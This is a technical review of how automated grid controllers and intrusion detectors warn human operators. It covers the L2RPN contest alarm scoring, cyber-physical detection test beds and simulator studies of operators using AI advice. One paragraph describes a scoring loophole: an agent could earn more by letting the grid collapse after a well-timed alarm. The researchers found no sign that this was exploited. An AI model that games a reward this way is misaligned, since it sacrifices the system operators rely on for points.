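The paper's formula for timing does not match its own results. It makes the credit fall in a straight line on either side of 35 minutes. An alarm 40 minutes ahead would then earn 80 points for the right region and about 53 for the wrong one, but the published table gives 64. The contest's software explains the difference. In RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alarmReward*, the credit follows a quadratic curve. With $L$ as the lead time in minutes and $F$ as the factor for the region (1 if right, 2/3 if wrong), the score is

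$$S = 100\left[1 - \left(\frac{L-35}{25}\right)^2\right]F$$

For an alarm 40 minutes ahead in the wrong region, this gives 96 × 2/3 = 64. The curve reproduces every positive score that the two best agents earned in weeks when they failed:

| Lead time | Straight line, right / wrong region | Quadratic, right / wrong region | Published scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 20 / 13.3 | 36 / 24 | 24 |
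| 20 minutes | 40 / 26.7 | 64 / 42.7 | 42.7 (twice) |
| 35 minutes | 100 / 66.7 | 100 / 66.7 | 100 and 66.7 |
| 40 minutes | 80 / 53.3 | 96 / 64 | 64 (twice) |
| 45 minutes | 60 / 40 | 84 / 56 | 56 (twice) |

The match with all nine published scores is better evidence for the quadratic formula than the code, which is inconclusive on its own. The code's default for the wrong region is a half, not two thirds, and the program that combines the contest scores, RTE's *Source code for grid2op.utils.icaps_2021_scores*, calls a separate alarm routine. The journal version of *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2022) still gives the straight-line formula. Anyone who rebuilds the contest from the paper would penalize small timing errors too heavily, because an alarm ten minutes off the ideal loses 40 percent of its credit under the straight-line formula and 16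 percent under the quadratic.

The total score gave the alarm a weight of 0.3 and the cost of running the grid, including failures, a weight of 0.7. Based on the ranges in Marot's slides, the alarm could change the score for a week by up to 90 points and the running cost by up to 140. Entrants therefore had good reason to work on both warnings and running the grid.

The alarm score had one possible loophole. An agent that had just sent a well-timed alarm would score higher by letting the grid collapse as warned than by keeping it running for another two hours and then failing without a new warning. Marot and colleagues saw no sign in the failed weeks that the best agents had exploited this.

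### What the two best agents did

The winning agent, Xd_silly, scored 57.45 in total, ahead of SupremaciaChina at 47.63. Each kept the grid running in 16 of the 24 weeks. Xd_silly gave a valid warning in five of its eight failures and SupremaciaChina in four. Nearly two thirds of the gap between their totals came from the alarm score. However, their warning rates differ by only one scenario, so the ranking is weak evidence of which warning method would be better in general.

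Xd_silly uses a neural network to predict how actions would affect the loading of lines, looks for good sequences of up to four actions, and simulates the most promising ones. It sends an alarm only when it finds no sequence that should relieve an overload, so an alarm means that the agent has already looked for a solution and failed to find one.

SupremaciaChina picks actions from a list of remedies that worked in the past and does not plan several steps ahead. Its alarm rule checks for overloads and disconnected lines, and a trained model also estimates whether an alarm would be appropriate. It sent 0.78 alarms a day, compared with 0.63 for Xd_silly. It spent 10 percent of the time with too little budget to send another, compared with 1.5 percent for Xd_silly.

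In one January week, for example, SupremaciaChina sent an alarm on the third evening, 75 minutes before the grid collapsed, which was too early to count. It then had no budget left for another alarm. It made a long series of switching actions that took the grid far from its normal layout, and the grid failed without further warning, for a score of −200. Xd_silly got through the same evening with four actions and kept the grid running until about an hour and a half before the end of the week. It still had enough budget to warn 20 minutes before the failure.

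Xd_silly sent an alarm exactly ten minutes before the collapse in all three of its failures that the contest counted as unwarned, and SupremaciaChina did so in three of its four. The quadratic curve reaches zero at ten minutes, so the contest gave these alarms no credit. Many of these collapses came right after the opponent disconnected a high-voltage line. An overloaded line disconnects after about 15 minutes, so an agent that waits for an overload before sending an alarm can hardly give more than 15 minutes' notice.

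Ten minutes is too short for a new study of the grid, but an operator with a remedy already prepared could still switch a line. The score of −200 therefore understates how useful such a warning might be in a control room with rehearsed responses.

The agents were worse at locating the trouble, and only one of the nine valid alarms earned full credit for its region. Some of the good timing was also luck. Marot and colleagues found that in two of the weeks, both agents had sent their last alarm at about the right moment because they had run out of budget, and would probably have sent another if they had had more. The researchers concluded that neither agent was trustworthy enough yet.

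### Why a more capable agent is harder to warn about

To find out what makes a good alarm, the organisers split the agent into two programs, one that acts on the grid and one that sends alarms. Under the first alarm rule, if one line was out of service and another was overloaded, the program sent an alarm for the region of the overload. The organisers paired this rule with a passive agent that never acts and with an active one that uses simulation to search for remedies. Neither agent completed any of the 24 month-long test scenarios, so a perfect alarm would have given a valid warning in all of them.

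They then added a second rule. The alarm program simulated the loss of each line the opponent could attack, and sent an alarm if a loss caused a serious overload and the program had not sent an alarm recently. This is the contingency analysis that control rooms ordinarily run, used here to trigger a warning before anything has failed.

| Alarm rule | Valid warnings, passive agent | Valid warnings, active agent |
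|---|---|---|
| Overload while a line is out | 14 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| The same, plus simulated line losses | 21 of 24 | 13 of 24 |

The better rule nearly solved the problem for the passive agent but helped the active one much less. For the passive agent, an overload with a line out almost always leads to failure, because nothing will relieve it. The active agent relieves many overloads, so the same signal is often a false alarm. Suppose it relieves 90 of every 100 overloads. A rule that sends an alarm for each overload would waste 90 alarms for every ten useful ones, and those 90 would use up two months of the attention budget. The agent would often have no alarm left when a real failure came.

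The remaining failures are also harder to predict, because a capable agent prevents the slow and obvious ones but still fails in sudden or complicated situations. When Marot and colleagues examined the failures without a valid warning, most involved either an empty budget or an abrupt collapse after an attack. To predict these failures, the alarm program has to predict what the agent will do next as well as what will happen on the grid, and a rule based only on line flows has no information about the agent.

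A company that improves its controller would therefore have to test it with the alarm again, even if the grid hasn't changed, because the old alarm may no longer work. The result also adds to Bainbridge's argument, because as the controller improves, a larger share of the remaining takeovers come with little or no notice.

Marot and colleagues expected alarms trained on data to do better than fixed rules, but their evidence was thin. The trained part of SupremaciaChina's alarm had improved its score by a few points on practice scenarios, and they did not test a trained alarm with the active agent. Xd_silly suggests another approach, which is to warn the operator when the agent's own search for a remedy fails. This at least uses information about what the agent can do.

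### The 2023 edition: alerts about a possible failure

The 2022 edition seems to have left warnings out of the score. RTE's *Source code for grid2op.utils.l2rpn_wcci_2022_scores* loads a single score function and no alarm routine. Warnings returned in 2023 in a different form. *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024), a white paper by Artelys, the company that won, explains that an agent had to raise an alert when it anticipated that it might not cope with a line failure in the next hour.

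This changes what the agent has to predict. In 2021 it had to predict when the grid would fail, which depended partly on when a deliberately random opponent struck. In 2023 it had to predict only whether it could handle the loss of a particular line at that moment. This resembles the N-1 rule, but it depends on the controller's ability to respond as well as the strength of the grid. An example agent that RTE (2023) supplied with the software makes this prediction by simulating the loss of each line the opponent can attack, and raises alerts for the worst cases.

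The software also includes a reward for training agents to use alerts. By default, RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alertReward* gives these points each time the opponent disconnects a line:

| | Grid survives the next hour | Grid fails within the hour |
|---|---|---|
| Alert in place when the line was lost | −1 | +2 |
| No alert | +1 | −10 |

There is no attention budget here. A needless alert costs a point directly, whereas in 2021 it cost only the chance to send another alarm later. The four numbers imply a threshold. If $p$ is the probability that the grid will fail after the loss of the line, an alert earns $2p - (1-p)$ on average and silence earns $-10p + (1-p)$. The alert is the better choice when

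$$3p - 1 > 1 - 11p \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \tfrac{1}{7}$$

An agent that follows this reward should alert the operator when the risk of failure reaches 14 percent, even though most alerts at that level will prove needless. If the penalty for an unwarned failure were 4 points instead of 10, the threshold would rise to 25 percent. Choosing the penalty therefore means judging how many false alerts an operator should tolerate to avoid one failure without warning, and a grid company would need to make that judgement with its own operators. The contest used a separate routine for its final score, so the 14 percent threshold applies to training and may not be the one that decided the ranking.

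The 2023 grid was larger, with 118 substations and 186 lines, and the software came with 832 weeks of scenarios for training. The scoring program from RTE (2023) gives a weight of 0.6 to operation, 0.25 to the alerts (the "assistant" score) and 0.15 to the use of renewable energy. Those weights reproduce the totals that Artelys reports:

| Entrant | Total | Operation | Renewables | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
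| Artelys | 64.96 | 61.52 | 85.10 | 61.13 |
| Second place | 64.11 | 61.93 | 98.10 | 48.97 |
| Third place | 60.82 | 59.44 | 90.14 | 46.55 |

Artelys won because of its alerts. Without the assistant score, the runner-up would have come first, since it was slightly better at operation and clearly better at using renewables. As in 2021, the best agents differed more in how well they recognised situations they could not handle than in how well they ran the grid. The assistant score is a points total, so a score of 61 does not mean that 61 percent of the alerts were right.

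A second track in 2023 tested agents in a more realistic simulator than the one they had trained on. Artelys' agent dropped from 66.24 to 61.74 points and recovered to 63.29 after some retraining. This track left out the assistant score, so it gives no evidence on whether alerts learned in one simulator remain accurate in another. That matters a good deal for an assistant trained on simulations and then installed in a real control room, because an agent could keep most of its skill in the new setting while misjudging which situations it can't handle. Artelys considers the interface with the operator probably the most crucial problem still to solve before operators can use such agents.

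### Predicting an agent's failures from outside

A separate program can also learn to recognise when an agent is about to fail, without any change to the agent. Lehna (2024), in *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization*, collected failed scenarios from three agents on the grid of the 2022 edition, about 40,000 data points. Clustering sorted the failures into five types. The best prediction method, which combines many small decision trees, predicted failures with 82 percent accuracy and distinguished survival from failure in 87 percent of cases. The analysis also identified the measurements and regions of the grid that mattered most to the prediction. This could help with the weak point of the 2021 agents, since an operator needs to know where to look.

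These figures are promising, but an accuracy of 87 percent could still make for a poor alarm, because failures are rare in normal operation. Suppose a control room ran such a predictor hourly and it wrongly predicted failure 13 percent of the time when the grid was safe. It would raise about three false alarms a day, twice what the 2021 attention budget allows. Xd_silly failed about once every 16 simulated days, so at that rate an operator would get about fifty false alarms for each real one. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more failures.

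*RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), developed with major grid companies, turns the contest's simulator into a standard set of increasingly difficult control tasks. These shared tasks would make it easier to repeat the 2021 comparison of passive and active agents with much stronger controllers, and to see whether the controllers' remaining failures have become even harder to predict.

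## Test-bed studies: telling operators about an intrusion

The agents in those contests had to cope with failing lines, but their measurements were accurate. After an intrusion, the measurements that reach the operator and the controller may be wrong. Because tampering with a working grid would be dangerous, researchers study this problem on test beds, which connect real or emulated control equipment to a simulated or small-scale plant. Some of the most detailed work comes from nuclear engineering, where operators also depend heavily on displayed readings.

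A typical intrusion alert might report that an unknown device has joined a substation's network. To make this useful to a grid operator, software or staff must check whether the readings are physically consistent, compare the result with the network evidence, and work out what harm could follow.

### Joining network alerts to physical measurements

*Sherlock* (Wagner, Bader and colleagues, 2025) points out that network traffic can reveal a new device before it does any harm, and that physical measurements can expose a remote terminal unit that confirms commands without carrying them out. A mismatch between traffic and measurements is often the most relevant warning, according to the *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026). If the command log shows that a breaker has opened but measurements show current still flowing through it, either the log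 or the current reading is wrong, or the breaker is stuck.

Sen, Bader and colleagues (2026), in *Data4Cyber*, recorded both kinds of evidence in a laboratory with a real solar inverter, a battery and controllable loads. In one of their six attack scenarios, false electricity prices shifted the times at which the battery charged and discharged, but the traffic that controlled the battery showed little sign of tampering. They also found that several detectors caught attacks only by raising alarms much of the time.

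The strongest combined detectors are neural networks that give little insight into why they raised an alarm. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026) describes this as an obstacle to operators' trust. Simple physical rules are easier to explain. For example, a tank must fill when more water flows in than out. Two detectors on a water-treatment test bed use rules of this kind, and *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018) reports no false alarms from either in normal operation. However, the detectors can't distinguish an attack from a natural fault.

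### Estimating the true value with an adaptive Kalman filter

A physical check is more useful if it also tells the operator what the true value probably is. Lee, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Development of a method for securing the operator's situation awareness*, adapted a Kalman filter to do this for a nuclear plant. An ordinary Kalman filter predicts the state of a process from a model, then corrects the prediction with the latest readings. At each time step $k$, it calculates

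$$\hat{x}_k^- = A\hat{x}_{k-1} + Bu_{k-1} \qquad P_k^- = AP_{k-1}A^T + Q$$

$$K_k = P_k^-C^T\left(CP_k^-C^T + R\right)^{-1}$$

$$\hat{x}_k = \hat{x}_k^- + K_k\left(y_k - C\hat{x}_k^-\right) \qquad P_k = (I - K_kC)P_k^-$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the estimated state (the minus sign marks the prediction), $u$ is the control actions, such as valve flows, and $y$ is the displayed readings. The matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$ describe how the process develops, how it responds to control, and how its state appears in the readings. $P$, $Q$ and $R$ are the uncertainties of the estimate, the process and the readings. The gain $K$ sets how far a reading moves the estimate. The residual, $y_k - C\hat{x}_k$, is the remaining gap between the reading and the estimate. A large one suggests a false reading.

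In an ordinary filter, $R$ is fixed, so a false reading keeps distorting the estimate. The adaptive version raises $R$ for any reading whose residual stays large and lowers it for readings with small residuals. It repeats this process several times because one false reading can also enlarge the residuals of accurate readings linked to it.

Suppose the model predicts a water level of 7 metres, the display shows a false 6 metres, and both are equally uncertain ($P^- = R = 0.04$). The gain is then 0.5 and the estimate is 6.5 metres. If the filter raises $R$ to 3.96, the gain drops to 0.01 and the estimate becomes 6.99 metres. The residual between the estimate and the displayed reading grows from 0.5 to 0.99 metres, so the false reading is easier to spot and distorts the estimate less.

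Lee and colleagues tested the filter with hardware in the loop, connecting a real controller, pumps and valves to a simulated plant. They falsified the water level in the pressuriser, the vessel that regulates the pressure of the reactor's coolant, and treated any residual above 0.5 metres as a sign of manipulation. A sudden jump in the displayed level was easy to recognise even without the filter, but a slow downward drift was harder. Under the old procedure, operators responded to the drift by adding water, which raised the real level even though it had not fallen. A new procedure required them to check the reading once the residual passed 0.5 metres. They then used the filter's estimate, recognised that the real level was rising, and prevented a sharp increase.

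The paper describes no sample of operators, so its evidence that crews would use the information is much weaker than its evidence that the filter can supply the right information. The method also depends on reliable data about the valves and pumps. It may fail if more than half of the state readings are false, or if an intruder knows the plant's dynamics completely. Lee and colleagues left the exact rule for raising $R$ to later work, so another team could not rebuild the filter from the paper alone.

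Setting the alarm threshold also means trading detection speed against false alarms. A display that drifts by 5 centimetres a minute takes ten minutes to reach a half-metre threshold, but a lower threshold would react to more ordinary noise. *Detecting Cyber Attacks in Power System AGC Using a Drifted Ornstein-Uhlenbeck Process* (2026) examined thresholds from two to five standard deviations for automatic generation control and chose four. Higher thresholds gave fewer false alarms but slower detection. If the noise were normally distributed, a threshold of two standard deviations would give a false alarm in 4.6 percent of checks, and a threshold of four in 0.006 percent.

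### Telling an attack from a fault

The right response to a faulty reading may depend on its cause. An operator can usually replace a failed sensor's reading with one from a neighbouring sensor, but an intruder may have reached both. *Support for Reactor Operators in Case of Cyber-Security Threats* (Smidts, Ray and colleagues, 2019) presents a tool that distinguishes failures from intrusions. Equipment separate from the plant's own systems collects physical measurements, control signals and network data. The tool compares these data with the output of models and duplicate controllers, then calculates the probability that each digital component is normal, failed or compromised.

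The team designed 19 attacks and 7 faults for a feedwater control system connected to a full plant simulator. They tuned the tool on 11 of these events and tested it on the other 15. It identified the cause correctly in all 15 and the location in 14. This is a good result, but the test was small. A tool that was wrong about the cause 18 percent of the time would still get all 15 right in about one of every twenty such tests.

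Their prototype display puts three bars under each device, for "cyber", "safety" and "unknown". Each bar grows longer and more solid as its value rises, and fades into the background when all is normal. Operators can click on a device for details and any recommended response. The "unknown" bar is sensible because a crew can begin precautions that suit either cause without waiting for a diagnosis.

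The project also used game theory to work out responses. When the sensors were compromised but the computers were not, the recommended response was to replace the sensors with an approximate model of the process. At the start of an attack, the recommended response was to choose at random between that model (probability 0.58) and a backup computer (0.42). Choosing at random prevents the attacker from exploiting a fixed choice, but an operator might find it hard to defend to an accident inquiry.

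*Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs* (2026) addresses the same problem by tracing how measurements pass through a controller's program and affect its commands. It also examines when this analysis could produce the wrong diagnosis.

### How well detectors perform

Wagner and colleagues tested five detectors on a simulated medium-voltage grid with emulated communications. The 12-hour test included 17 or 18 attacks (the paper gives both numbers). None of the detectors did well at first, because maintenance and switching changed the grid's normal behaviour. The researchers then removed measurements that these changes strongly affected, which a real grid company could not do.

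| Detector | Attacks detected | False alarms | Average time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2SeqNN | 7 of 18 | 10 | 150 seconds |
| SIMPLE | 16 of 18 | 33 | 81 seconds |
| GeCo | 15 of 18 | 94 | 76 seconds |
| PASAD and Invariant | None | One continuous alarm each | – |

These delays would leave most of the twenty minutes available for the overloaded line, but the false alarms are a bigger problem. Demand and generation ran 14 times faster than normal, so the test compressed a week of grid changes into 12 hours. Even spread over a week, SIMPLE's 33 false alarms come to almost five a day, about three times the attention budget in the 2021 contest. Seq2SeqNN would stay roughly within that budget, but it missed most of the attacks.

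All of SIMPLE's false alarms came from legitimate events, compared with 30 of GeCo's 94. Giving SIMPLE the maintenance schedule might therefore help a great deal. Silencing it during maintenance would be risky, however, because an attack at that time would go unreported. Showing the scheduled work beside the alert would be safer.

Results also depend on the test bed. Sen, Bleser and Ulbig (2024), in *Digital Twin for Evaluating Detective Countermeasures in Smart Grid Cybersecurity*, ran the same scenarios five times in a physical laboratory and in its digital twin, a software copy of the laboratory. They compared three detectors and described the results in words, without detection or false-alarm rates. A detector based on the communication protocol's rules performed equally well in both settings, though it raised false alarms about routine commands. A statistical detector found every attack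 that affected power flows, but rated some as less severe in the laboratory, where real equipment made normal readings more variable. A company that sets its alarm levels on a digital twin should therefore adjust them on real equipment before using them to rank alerts.

In *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Testbed for Nuclear Infrastructure*, Blakely, Li and colleagues (2025) used a month of recorded data from a liquid-sodium test facility. They altered copies of the data to imitate 15 kinds of attack at five levels of severity and tested four detectors, for a total of 300 experiments. They measured the probability that a detector gives altered data a higher anomaly score than normal data, which would be 0.5 for random guessing. The best detector averaged 0.785 and the worst 0.580. Stronger manipulation did not reliably make attacks easier to detect, so a low anomaly score is poor evidence that an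 attack is minor.

### Why a 1 percent false-alarm rate is too high

Lehna's failure predictor would raise mostly false alarms because grid failures are rare, and rare attacks cause the same problem for intrusion detectors. Moya, Hong and Wang (2018), in *Application of Correlation Indices on Intrusion Detection Systems*, give the probability that an alert is real. In an equivalent form, it is

$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alert}) = \frac{p_D\,p_0}{p_D\,p_0 + p_F(1-p_0)}$$

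where $p_0$ is the share of checks made during an attack, $p_D$ the probability of detecting an attack, and $p_F$ the false-alarm rate. The table below applies this to a million checks, of which 1 in 10,000 takes place during an attack. Each detector catches 90 percent of attacks and has a 1 percent false-alarm rate. The last column assumes that network and physical detectors make independent errors and that an alert requires both.

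| | One detector | Two detectors must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Checks during an attack | 100 | 100 |
| Real alerts | 90 | 81 |
| False alerts | 9,999 | 100 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 0.9% | 45% |

In this example, more than 99 percent of a single detector's alerts are false. For half of them to be real, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.009 percent. Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in 2000, and *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) finds that the field still has no clear idea of how low a false-alarm rate needs to be.

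Requiring different kinds of data to agree greatly reduces false alarms, but it misses more attacks, including any that leave signs in only one kind of data. Errors are also rarely independent. For example, a maintenance crew may connect an unfamiliar laptop to the network while changing the flow on a line, so both the network and physical data can look suspicious at once.

If the single detector checks the grid once a minute, it produces about 14 false alerts a day. Sending them all to the control room would teach operators to ignore them. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), a study of malicious computer commands, argues that accepting more false alerts and having analysts sort them is better than missing real attacks. That is reasonable for a security team, but not for an operator with an overloaded line. Security staff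 should see the single-detector alerts, and the control room should receive only those that a second source supports or that could soon cause serious harm.

Capping the number of daily alerts without ranking them would be unsafe. *RADAMS* (2021) warns that attackers may trigger large numbers of alerts to exhaust the people who inspect them. Under a cap, harmless alerts could use up the day's allowance before an important one arrived.

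### Ranking alerts by physical consequence

Moya and colleagues ranked alerts by whether the suspect readings could lead the control centre to overload a line. Their software takes the readings that detectors flag and calculates how the control centre's programs would respond to them. If the response would overload an important line, the software groups the readings responsible, even if they come from different substations. An operator could then receive one warning about a threatened line instead of several apparently unrelated alerts.

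They tested this in a simulation of the New England grid with six substations. They assumed that the underlying detectors had a detection rate of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 10 percent. The method missed considerably fewer of the attacks that could cause an overload, but its false-alarm rate depended on how many lines it protected. With an overload threshold of 20 percent, the average rate was 17.7 percent for twelve lines and 6.3 percent for six. The lowest rate, for a single line and a 40 percent threshold, was 1.9 percent, still higher than the rate in the example above. Grid companies could therefore reserve control-room warnings for a short list of critical lines, but they would still need other evidence to confirm each warning.

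*Decision-Focused Learning for Cyber-Physical Risk-Aware Power Grid Operations* (2026) converts a detector's mistakes into a risk cost for each generator, with different penalties for missed attacks and false alarms, and includes those costs when planning the grid's operation.

After ranking, someone has to put the result into terms that an operator can use. For the overloaded line, a message might contain:

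- **Readings in doubt:** all flows and voltages from substation B since 14:10.
- **Best estimate:** the line is carrying 1,150 to 1,250 megawatts, although the screen shows 600.
- **Controls in doubt:** commands to substation B may not arrive, but those to substation A are working.
- **Likely cause:** probably an attack, possibly a fault.
- **Next step:** confirm the breaker's position by telephone. Security staff will send an update at 14:25.

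The location is especially important on a grid, because, as Wagner and colleagues note, travelling between substations to investigate takes time.

### When a controller stops trusting its neighbour

Controllers that share measurements can also spread false ones. As a defence, each controller can discard the highest and lowest values it receives and average the rest. If five neighbours report 229.9, 230.0, 230.1, 230.2 and 245 volts, the ordinary average is 233 volts, but the average without the two extremes is 230.1. This works only while false values are a small minority, and the controller may discard an accurate reading from a place where conditions differ.

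A controller that silently ignores a neighbour creates the problem Bainbridge described, in which automation hides a developing fault until it can no longer compensate. The controller should therefore show the operator which neighbour it has stopped using, since when, and what it is using instead. The operator or security staff should approve the neighbour's return, because a few normal readings do not prove that the intruder has gone.

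In Sen and colleagues' *Data4Cyber* laboratory, the battery controller normally combines an external price signal with local measurements, but it can run on local measurements alone if no price arrives. An operator who distrusts the prices could therefore disconnect the signal and keep the battery running. Controllers in other systems need a similar fallback, because without one they may stop working when an operator rejects a suspect data source.

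Moya and colleagues suggest that detectors at different substations could report suspicious events to each other directly or to a master system. They assume that this communication is secure, so a company would have to protect it separately from the network that may be compromised.

### Security staff, control rooms and other companies

An accurate alert helps only if it reaches the people who need it. In *PowerRange*, Bader, Wagner and Serror (2026) describe a training environment that connects control-room screens, office computers and telephones to a simulated grid. They held two one-day pilot sessions, with 11 and 15 professionals from the energy sector. Participants worked in separate rooms as managers, control-room operators, or staff responsible for the office and industrial networks.

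In both sessions, the intrusion detection system picked up the attackers' early activity, but the network staff did not notice its alerts. The researchers think this was probably because the staff had already sorted through many false alarms while setting up the system. As stress and the number of alerts increased, participants also struggled to use the system's records of where the attacks came from.

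The attackers then sent a blackmail message to the managers. In the first session, the managers failed to share it effectively, and the network staff continued to treat the disruption as a technical fault. Communication was much better in the second session, after the organisers had stressed its importance. The participants in that session were also international experts in grid security and had a simpler scenario, so the advice may not explain the whole improvement. In general, participants coordinated specific actions well but were worse at passing on information that did not require immediate action. Companies could require security staff to telephone the control room whenever they doubt a reading or command, even if they have no action to recommend.

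Companies can warn one another through sector information-sharing centres, such as the Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which NERC runs in North America. A warning from another company can make a local alert more credible. If it raises the share of checks made during an attack from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the probability that the single detector's alert is real rises from 0.9 percent to 48 percent. When security staff pass on such a warning, they should tell the control room which equipment is affected and how long to take extra care. They need permission to pass it on, since the centres' members often restrict who may see sensitive reports.

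### Building automation networks

Many building controllers use communication protocols designed for closed networks. Older versions of BACnet, a widely used protocol for building systems, let devices exchange commands without proving their identity. The newer BACnet Secure Connect adds encryption and authentication, but building equipment often stays in service for decades, so old and new devices may share a network.

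Physical checks can work well here. If a server room's cooling has stopped but its servers are still running at full power, a temperature reading that stays at 22 degrees for ten minutes is almost certainly wrong. The building controller could warn the facilities manager, stop using that sensor, and start standby cooling based on another sensor or the servers' own temperature readings.

A facilities manager may have no security team to sort alerts, so an intrusion warning must be even simpler than in a grid control room. The manager can often walk to the room and read an independent thermometer, which takes minutes and doesn't depend on the network. That check is only useful if the manager can control the equipment locally, so a building needs manual switches for critical cooling and ventilation, and staff who have practised using them.

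## Simulator experiments: operators working with alarms and AI advice

RTE's contests used a formula to represent the operator's attention, and no person received the alarms. In simulator experiments, a person acts as the operator. The most detailed set used a simulated chemical plant instead of a grid, but the work is similar. One person watches several screens, sorts alarms, finds the right procedure and adjusts equipment before the process crosses a limit.

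### One plant, four control rooms

*Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. The 92 volunteers had an average age of 25. Most were master's students in chemical engineering at the Politecnico di Torino in Italy, and a few were doctoral candidates or professors. Each participant watched a short video, trained for 30 to 45 minutes, and then handled three faults in runs of 15 to 18 minutes.

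The researchers formed four groups of 23, each with one more aid than the group before:

| Group | Alarm list | Procedures | AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All alarms in white | On paper | No |
| 2 | Coloured by priority | On paper | No |
| 3 | Coloured by priority | On screen | No |
| 4 | Coloured by priority | On screen | Yes |

In the first scenario, the controller that maintains the methanol tank's pressure fails, and the operator has to adjust the flow of nitrogen by hand. If the pressure drops too far, air can enter the tank and form a flammable mixture. In the second, the nitrogen supply fails, and the operator has to switch to a slow backup and reduce the pump's power in the meantime. In the third, a cooling fault that only a field worker can repair threatens to overheat the reactor. The operator has to keep the temperature down for 18 minutes during an alarm flood, a burst of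 alarms that arrive faster than one person can handle.

Group 4's advice came from two programs. An influence diagram, a model of causes, consequences and their probabilities, checked for faults and selected the procedure steps that applied at that moment, which it could often do before the first alarm. Where a step required an exact setting, such as how far to open a valve, an agent trained by reinforcement learning suggested the number. The participant then had to click a button to accept the advice and carry it out by hand, which is level 4 on the scale of automation described earlier.

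### Ranking the alarms in a flood

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, analysed the simulator's logs for 87 of the participants. Colouring the alarms made little difference in the first two scenarios, which had few alarms. In the alarm flood, Group 2 failed less often than Group 1 (p = 0.034) and kept the reactor under control for longer (p = 0.002). The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the colours had no effect. By the researchers' definition, the time measures survival in this scenario, so longer is better, although they discuss it as if it were a slower response.

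The two groups had about the same number of alarms in the flood, so the colours helped people choose between alarms without reducing their number. The evidence for this benefit is moderate. The researchers made 31 comparisons between the groups and reported no correction for multiple comparisons, so one or two would probably have p-values below 0.05 by chance. They also reported no effect sizes for performance.

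The 2024 paper does give enough data for a rough estimate of how much the participants' own ratings differed between groups. In the flood, Group 2 rated the help it received in telling priorities apart at 4.14 on average, and Group 1 rated it at 2.19. The gap is about one and a half standard deviations, which is very large, but it mainly confirms that people notice when a display gives them no priorities.

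In *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report that a supervisor in the third scenario told participants to ignore minor alarms and concentrate on the reactor alarm, but none of them did. A grid company that expects its operators to disregard minor alarms during a storm should therefore design the display to help them do so. The design of command buttons also matters, as one participant who wanted to close a window pressed the emergency shutdown instead because both buttons were blue.

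### Advice worked until the settings changed too fast

The fairest test of the AI advice compares Group 4, which received it, with Group 3, which had the same alarms and on-screen procedures but no advice. In the first two scenarios, participants with advice reacted sooner, restored the pressure faster and had fewer alarms, with p-values mostly below 0.001. In the second scenario, their settings were also more accurate and the consequences milder. In the flood scenario, the only significant difference was that participants with advice acknowledged more alarms.

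The advice did not significantly reduce the rate of outright failure in any scenario. In the first scenario, hardly anyone failed with or without it, so there was little room for improvement. The advice mainly saved time, which is still valuable because an operator who restores the pressure early has longer to respond if something else goes wrong.

For the flood, the 2025 paper contains two estimates of the chance of success, and they rank the groups differently:

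| Estimated chance of success in the flood | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Logistic regression | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

From the first row, Amazu and colleagues conclude that coloured alarms with paper procedures may work best in very difficult situations. The second row would rank the AI group best, but that ranking deserves less weight because the regression appears to treat the group number as a quantity with a single coefficient, so its estimates can only rise or fall steadily from Group 1 to Group 4. However, the differences in failure between Groups 2 and 3, and between Groups 3 and 4, were also not significant. The data support coloured alarms over white ones, but they do not show whether paper procedures work better than AI advice.

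Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) show in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* that the agent's suggested cooling temperature swung up and down continually, which is a likely reason for the weak result in the flood. A program can follow such a pattern exactly, but a person who has to read each number, enter it and deal with alarms in between can't keep up. Abbas and colleagues suggest either letting the software make the adjustments itself or leaving the problem to the operator without such precise advice. Grids already use the first approach to handle frequency.

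Amazu and colleagues observed that many people in Group 4 preferred the procedures to the AI's advice, and that some turned to the AI only when they ran short of time. Those who tried to follow both sometimes thought that the two conflicted and stopped using the AI. The researchers recommend that operators use their own judgement first and choose when to see a suggestion. This would keep operators in practice, but an overloaded operator may not ask for help, so urgent advice probably needs to appear automatically.

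### Lower workload, and perhaps lower situation awareness

Abbas and colleagues compared 47 participants with and without AI advice (the reported group sizes, 23 and 25, add up to 48). Those with advice worked faster and more accurately and reported a lower workload. Their situation awareness was lower according to the paper's results and discussion, but higher according to its abstract and conclusion. The detailed comparison supports the lower score, but it gives only averages on a chart, without effect sizes.

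The measures need some explanation. For workload, participants filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire with six ratings: mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration, and how well the person thinks they did. For awareness, the researchers used two methods. The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) is a questionnaire that people complete after the run, and its score is

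$$U - (D - S)$$

where $U$ is how well they feel they understood the situation, $D$ how demanding it was, and $S$ how much attention they had available and put in. Suppose an operator's ratings add up to 15 for understanding, 12 for demand and 20 for attention. The score is 23. If good advice lets the same operator relax, so that attention drops to 14, the score falls to 17 even though understanding has not changed.

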